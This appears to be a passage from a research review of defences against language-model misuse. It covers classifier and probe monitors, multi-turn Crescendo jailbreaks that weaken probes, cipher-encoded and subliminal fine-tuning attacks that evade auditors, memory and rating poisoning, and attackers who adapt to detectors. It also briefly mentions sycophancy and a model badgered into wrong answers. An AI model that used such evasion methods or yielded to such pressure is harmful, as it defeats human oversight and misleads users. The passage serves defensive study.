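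Two separate classifiers can miss replies that look harmless on their own but not alongside the question. The 2026 version therefore classifies each reply together with the conversation that led to it. To save money, a very cheap first check screens all traffic and passes only about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to break four versions of the system. The testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" in the table is an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

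| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | High-risk vulnerabilities | Testers' queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with the cheapest first check | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

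The saving in cost is large, but the gain in security is less certain because the testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the first and last systems were equally easy to break, there would still be about a 15% chance of the 14 vulnerabilities splitting at least this favourably to the last one. The systems also protected different models, and some of the trials had different payment rules. Better evidence for the last system is that no attack obtained answers to all eight questions at that level of detail in about 1,700 hours of testing, whereas four attacks did so against the first.

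The size of the fall in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, depends on the baseline. The 0.38% comes from the original 2025 trial, but the rebuilt version of that system in the table refused only 0.073%. Measured from that figure, refusals fell by about a third. The 0.05% covers Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025 and includes refusals of any real attacks, so the false alarm rate on that traffic was at most 0.05%.

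All of these monitors check for dangerous information, so they would miss a user who badgers the quiz assistant into answering C. A monitor for that kind of pressure would need to check for other signs, such as repeated objections that add no new argument.

### Signals inside the model

The first check in Anthropic's latest system is a probe, a simple classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it protects. The model has already computed these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. In one example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. On roughly 7,000 recorded attempts by testers, about 1.4% of attacks got past the best probe. The probe and the separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, so the two together did better than either alone.

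Probes can fail badly when a conversation differs from their training data. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) trained probes on single questions and replies from two versions of Llama 3 8B. One version had been further trained with circuit breakers, a method that disrupts the model's internal activity when it starts to write something harmful. The probes distinguished harmful from harmless text with more than 99% accuracy. This figure may be too high, because the researchers seem to have divided the data by token, which would put parts of the same reply in both the training and test sets.

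Bullwinkel and colleagues then applied the probes to the final, harmful replies from five successful Crescendo attacks. They kept each reply the same and varied how many earlier turns the model read before it. As they added turns, the probes classified less of the reply as harmful, usually with a sharp drop when the first earlier turn was added. Pasting the whole conversation into a single user message gave nearly the same result, so the content mattered more than who had written it. This may explain why circuit breakers, which had held a range of single-message attacks to an average success rate of 3.8%, let through 54.2% of automated Crescendo attacks. However, the researchers found the automated judge unreliable, so they carried out the five attacks by hand.

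In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) studied three small models and three attacks, including Crescendo. They calculated a "harmfulness direction" by subtracting the model's average activations in harmless conversations from those in attacks. They then used AUROC to measure how well positions along this direction separated the two kinds of conversation. AUROC is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless conversation, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Separation improved as the conversations went on, and it was best when the model had read the full history.

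The two results are compatible. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained on single exchanges and read the model's reply, while Husieva and Alvarez got their best direction from whole attack conversations and read the end of the attacker's message. The signal appears to be present, but not in the place that a detector trained on single messages measures. A direction learned from one attack worked less well on the others, especially when X-Teaming was involved.

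Neither study predicted a failure before it happened. Bullwinkel and colleagues analysed attacks they already knew had worked. Husieva and Alvarez suggest that models may represent a conversation as harmful well before the attack succeeds, but later messages in an attack are also more explicit, which makes them easier to separate from harmless ones. They also found that the harmfulness direction was only weakly related to whether the attack succeeded. A monitor could therefore detect a harmful conversation without being able to predict whether the model would comply.

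A proper test of forecasting would fix the detector beforehand, give it only the early turns, and include attacks that later failed. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026) studies this problem using only text, without access to activations. It labels the earlier turns whose information the harmful reply later reuses, which helps distinguish real preparation from messages that only sound alarming.

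Persona vectors apply the same idea to character. Each is a direction in a model's activations for a trait such as sycophancy or malice, and a monitor can measure how far a conversation or a training run moves the model along it. The "toxic persona" feature is a related measure, but Wang and colleagues found it in copies of GPT-4o that were already misaligned. Li, Dai and colleagues took their distance measure before fine-tuning, so it is closer to a forecast, though a real forecast would require choosing the network layer beforehand.

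### Training data and retrained models

A company that sells fine-tuning can look for signs of harmful training before anyone uses the new model. The simplest check is to run each training example through a content filter. This fails when every example looks harmless by itself, for instance because the harmful ones are written in a code that the training also teaches.

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) assembled eight attacks that get past such filters and five harmless fine-tuned models for comparison. Their auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, which could read the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run a safety test of 330 harmful requests. It then gave a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers audited each model 20 times with each set of tools.

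| Tools | Detected with no false alarms | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and a safety test adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
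| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Comparing a model's answers before and after fine-tuning was almost useless when the auditing agent didn't know what to ask. The agent found clues in the training data. In one audit, it worked out a cipher from three training examples and sent both models a harmful question written in it. The original model gave a confused reply, and the fine-tuned model answered the question. A summary of the entire dataset also helped the agent find an attack in which only 1% of the examples were harmful. The hardest attack to detect trained the model on plain number sequences written by a misaligned model.

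The headline detection rate of 56.2% with all tools depends on allowing one false alarm. Each set of tools had 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% false alarm rate means one audit. With no false alarms allowed, detection was only 6.2%. The adapted safety test gave steadier results, between 45.3% and 57.6% at all three false alarm rates. Detection without false alarms also rose from 5.6% to 49.4% when another agent reviewed ten audits of the same model, using only the data and questions, but this took more than ten times as much work.

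Some of the false alarms pointed to real but unintended damage. For example, a model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests. The provider may want to know about such damage, but a score that doesn't distinguish it from an attack is a poor basis for accusing a customer.

An auditor that looks for danger would probably give a low score to a quiz model that always answers C. Counting the model's answer letters before and after fine-tuning would expose the bias immediately, provided the provider knew that the letters mattered. A provider also has to run the audit, so auditing can't protect published weights.

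### Checks on memory and ratings

A record of origin states whether a saved note came from the user, a web page, an email or the agent itself. An agent could then treat text from a web page as information rather than an instruction, and a user could delete everything that came from one source. That would make cleaning up easier than it was in *MemSecBench*, where agents often deleted legitimate notes too.

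The record of a text's origin would need to carry over to any copy. Agents in *MemoryDojo* repeated planted instructions in new notes, and such a note looks trustworthy if it lists the agent as its author.

Two tests come close to this idea. Liu and colleagues tested a system message that marks material as untrusted. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026) tested checks on the integrity of a conversation's history, including one that keeps separate channels of text apart. With a crude check or either of two more selective ones, models adopted the attacker's false premise in at most 2.4% of cases. The crude check flagged between 33% and 100% of harmless turns, while the selective ones flagged none. With one model, the judge reported that 2.7% and 5.5% of replies in two harmless tests had adopted a premise that nobody had supplied, so the small rates under attack may be mostly judging errors.

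An anomaly check looks for records or ratings that don't fit the rest. For memory, it compares records with one another. For ratings, it could look for an account that keeps approving the same claim.

A per-user limit caps how many ratings from one account enter the training data. In the *LLM Hypnosis* experiment, the attack with false financial news took 100 poisoned ratings. If a developer used at most five ratings per account, the same attack would need 20 accounts. This makes the attack more expensive, but only slightly for someone who can create accounts cheaply.

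The rating experiments report no detection rate for any of these measures. Even if users' ratings contributed to the sycophantic update of GPT-4o, neither a limit nor an anomaly check would have prevented it, because no single account would have stood out.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are attacks, and a monitor detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. It would catch 95 attacks and flag about 1,000 harmless conversations, so only about 9% of its flags would be correct.

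| Monitor | Attacks caught | False alarms | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% detection, 1% false alarms | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 95% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 95% detection, 0.01% false alarms | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| The second monitor, then another check with 90% detection and 1% false alarms | 86 | 10 | 90% |

Raising the detection rate in the second row to 100% would add only five correct flags. Cutting the false alarm rate would help far more. A second check is an efficient way to do this, but the last row assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both wrongly flag the same chemistry homework, the second check removes fewer false alarms. One reason to combine a probe with a separate classifier is that their errors overlap less.

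The same arithmetic applies to the trials. If 10,000 of the million conversations (1%) resembled TurnGate's technical look-alikes, TurnGate would block about 1,660 of those 10,000 and stop about 82 attacks. If 10 of 10,000 fine-tuning jobs were malicious, the auditing agent with all its tools would catch five or six and raise about 100 false alarms.

The harm from false positives depends on what happens after a flag. If the product only withholds one reply, a thousand false positives in a million conversations may be tolerable. If a person spends five minutes reviewing each flag, 1,095 flags take about 91 hours. Suspending accounts based on flags alone would punish about ten innocent users for every attacker.

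### Attackers who adapt

Detectors generally do worse against attackers who adapt to them. Shen and colleagues tested this by letting an automated attacker see when TurnGate had blocked it, then go back and try another route. Attacks succeeded 26% of the time after one round of up to five attempts, and nearly 68% after five rounds. Five independent rounds, each with a 26% chance of success, would give a 78% chance of at least one success, so the extra attempts alone could explain the rise. The other defences in that comparison did worse than TurnGate.

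An attack's success depends on the attacker's skill as well as persistence. Anthropic's paid testers found no method that got the two-stage system without the probe to answer all eight questions, but experts outside that programme did find such methods, with considerable effort and automated tools. A test on recorded attacks, such as the one that gave the probe's 1.4%, doesn't measure the effect of skill, because recorded attacks can't change in response to a refusal.

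Other trials have hardly tested attackers who adapt to the detection method. Ma and colleagues warn that attacks designed against THRD's prompts or scoring could succeed more often. Egler and colleagues tried to distract their auditor with misleading training data and failed, but they expect a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

A company can limit an attacker's ability to adapt by restricting an account after several blocked attempts. This gives the attacker fewer tries, but it also makes false alarms more harmful to ordinary users who work on sensitive subjects.

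### Linking conversations and privacy

The trials don't measure how cross-session monitoring affects users' privacy. To link conversations, a company must know which ones belong to the same person, for example through an account or payment details, and it must keep records that it might otherwise delete. Questions about a medicine, a custody hearing and a night shift reveal little separately, but together they could identify a person and expose their health and family life.

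Attackers can avoid being linked by opening a new account for each part of a task, so the burden also falls more heavily on ordinary users who stay signed in. Linking would work best against attackers who don't take this precaution, which may include some of those in the Talos logs.

A company could reduce the intrusion on privacy by linking conversations only after one of them is flagged, or by storing risk scores instead of text. Both precautions weaken the monitor against attacks split across conversations. If someone splits a task well, no single conversation is flagged, so the linking never begins. Storing only a score discards the partial goals and intermediate results that Li and colleagues say a monitor must keep to recognise the whole task. They tested no split attacks, so their survey contains no measured gain in detection to weigh against the loss of privacy.
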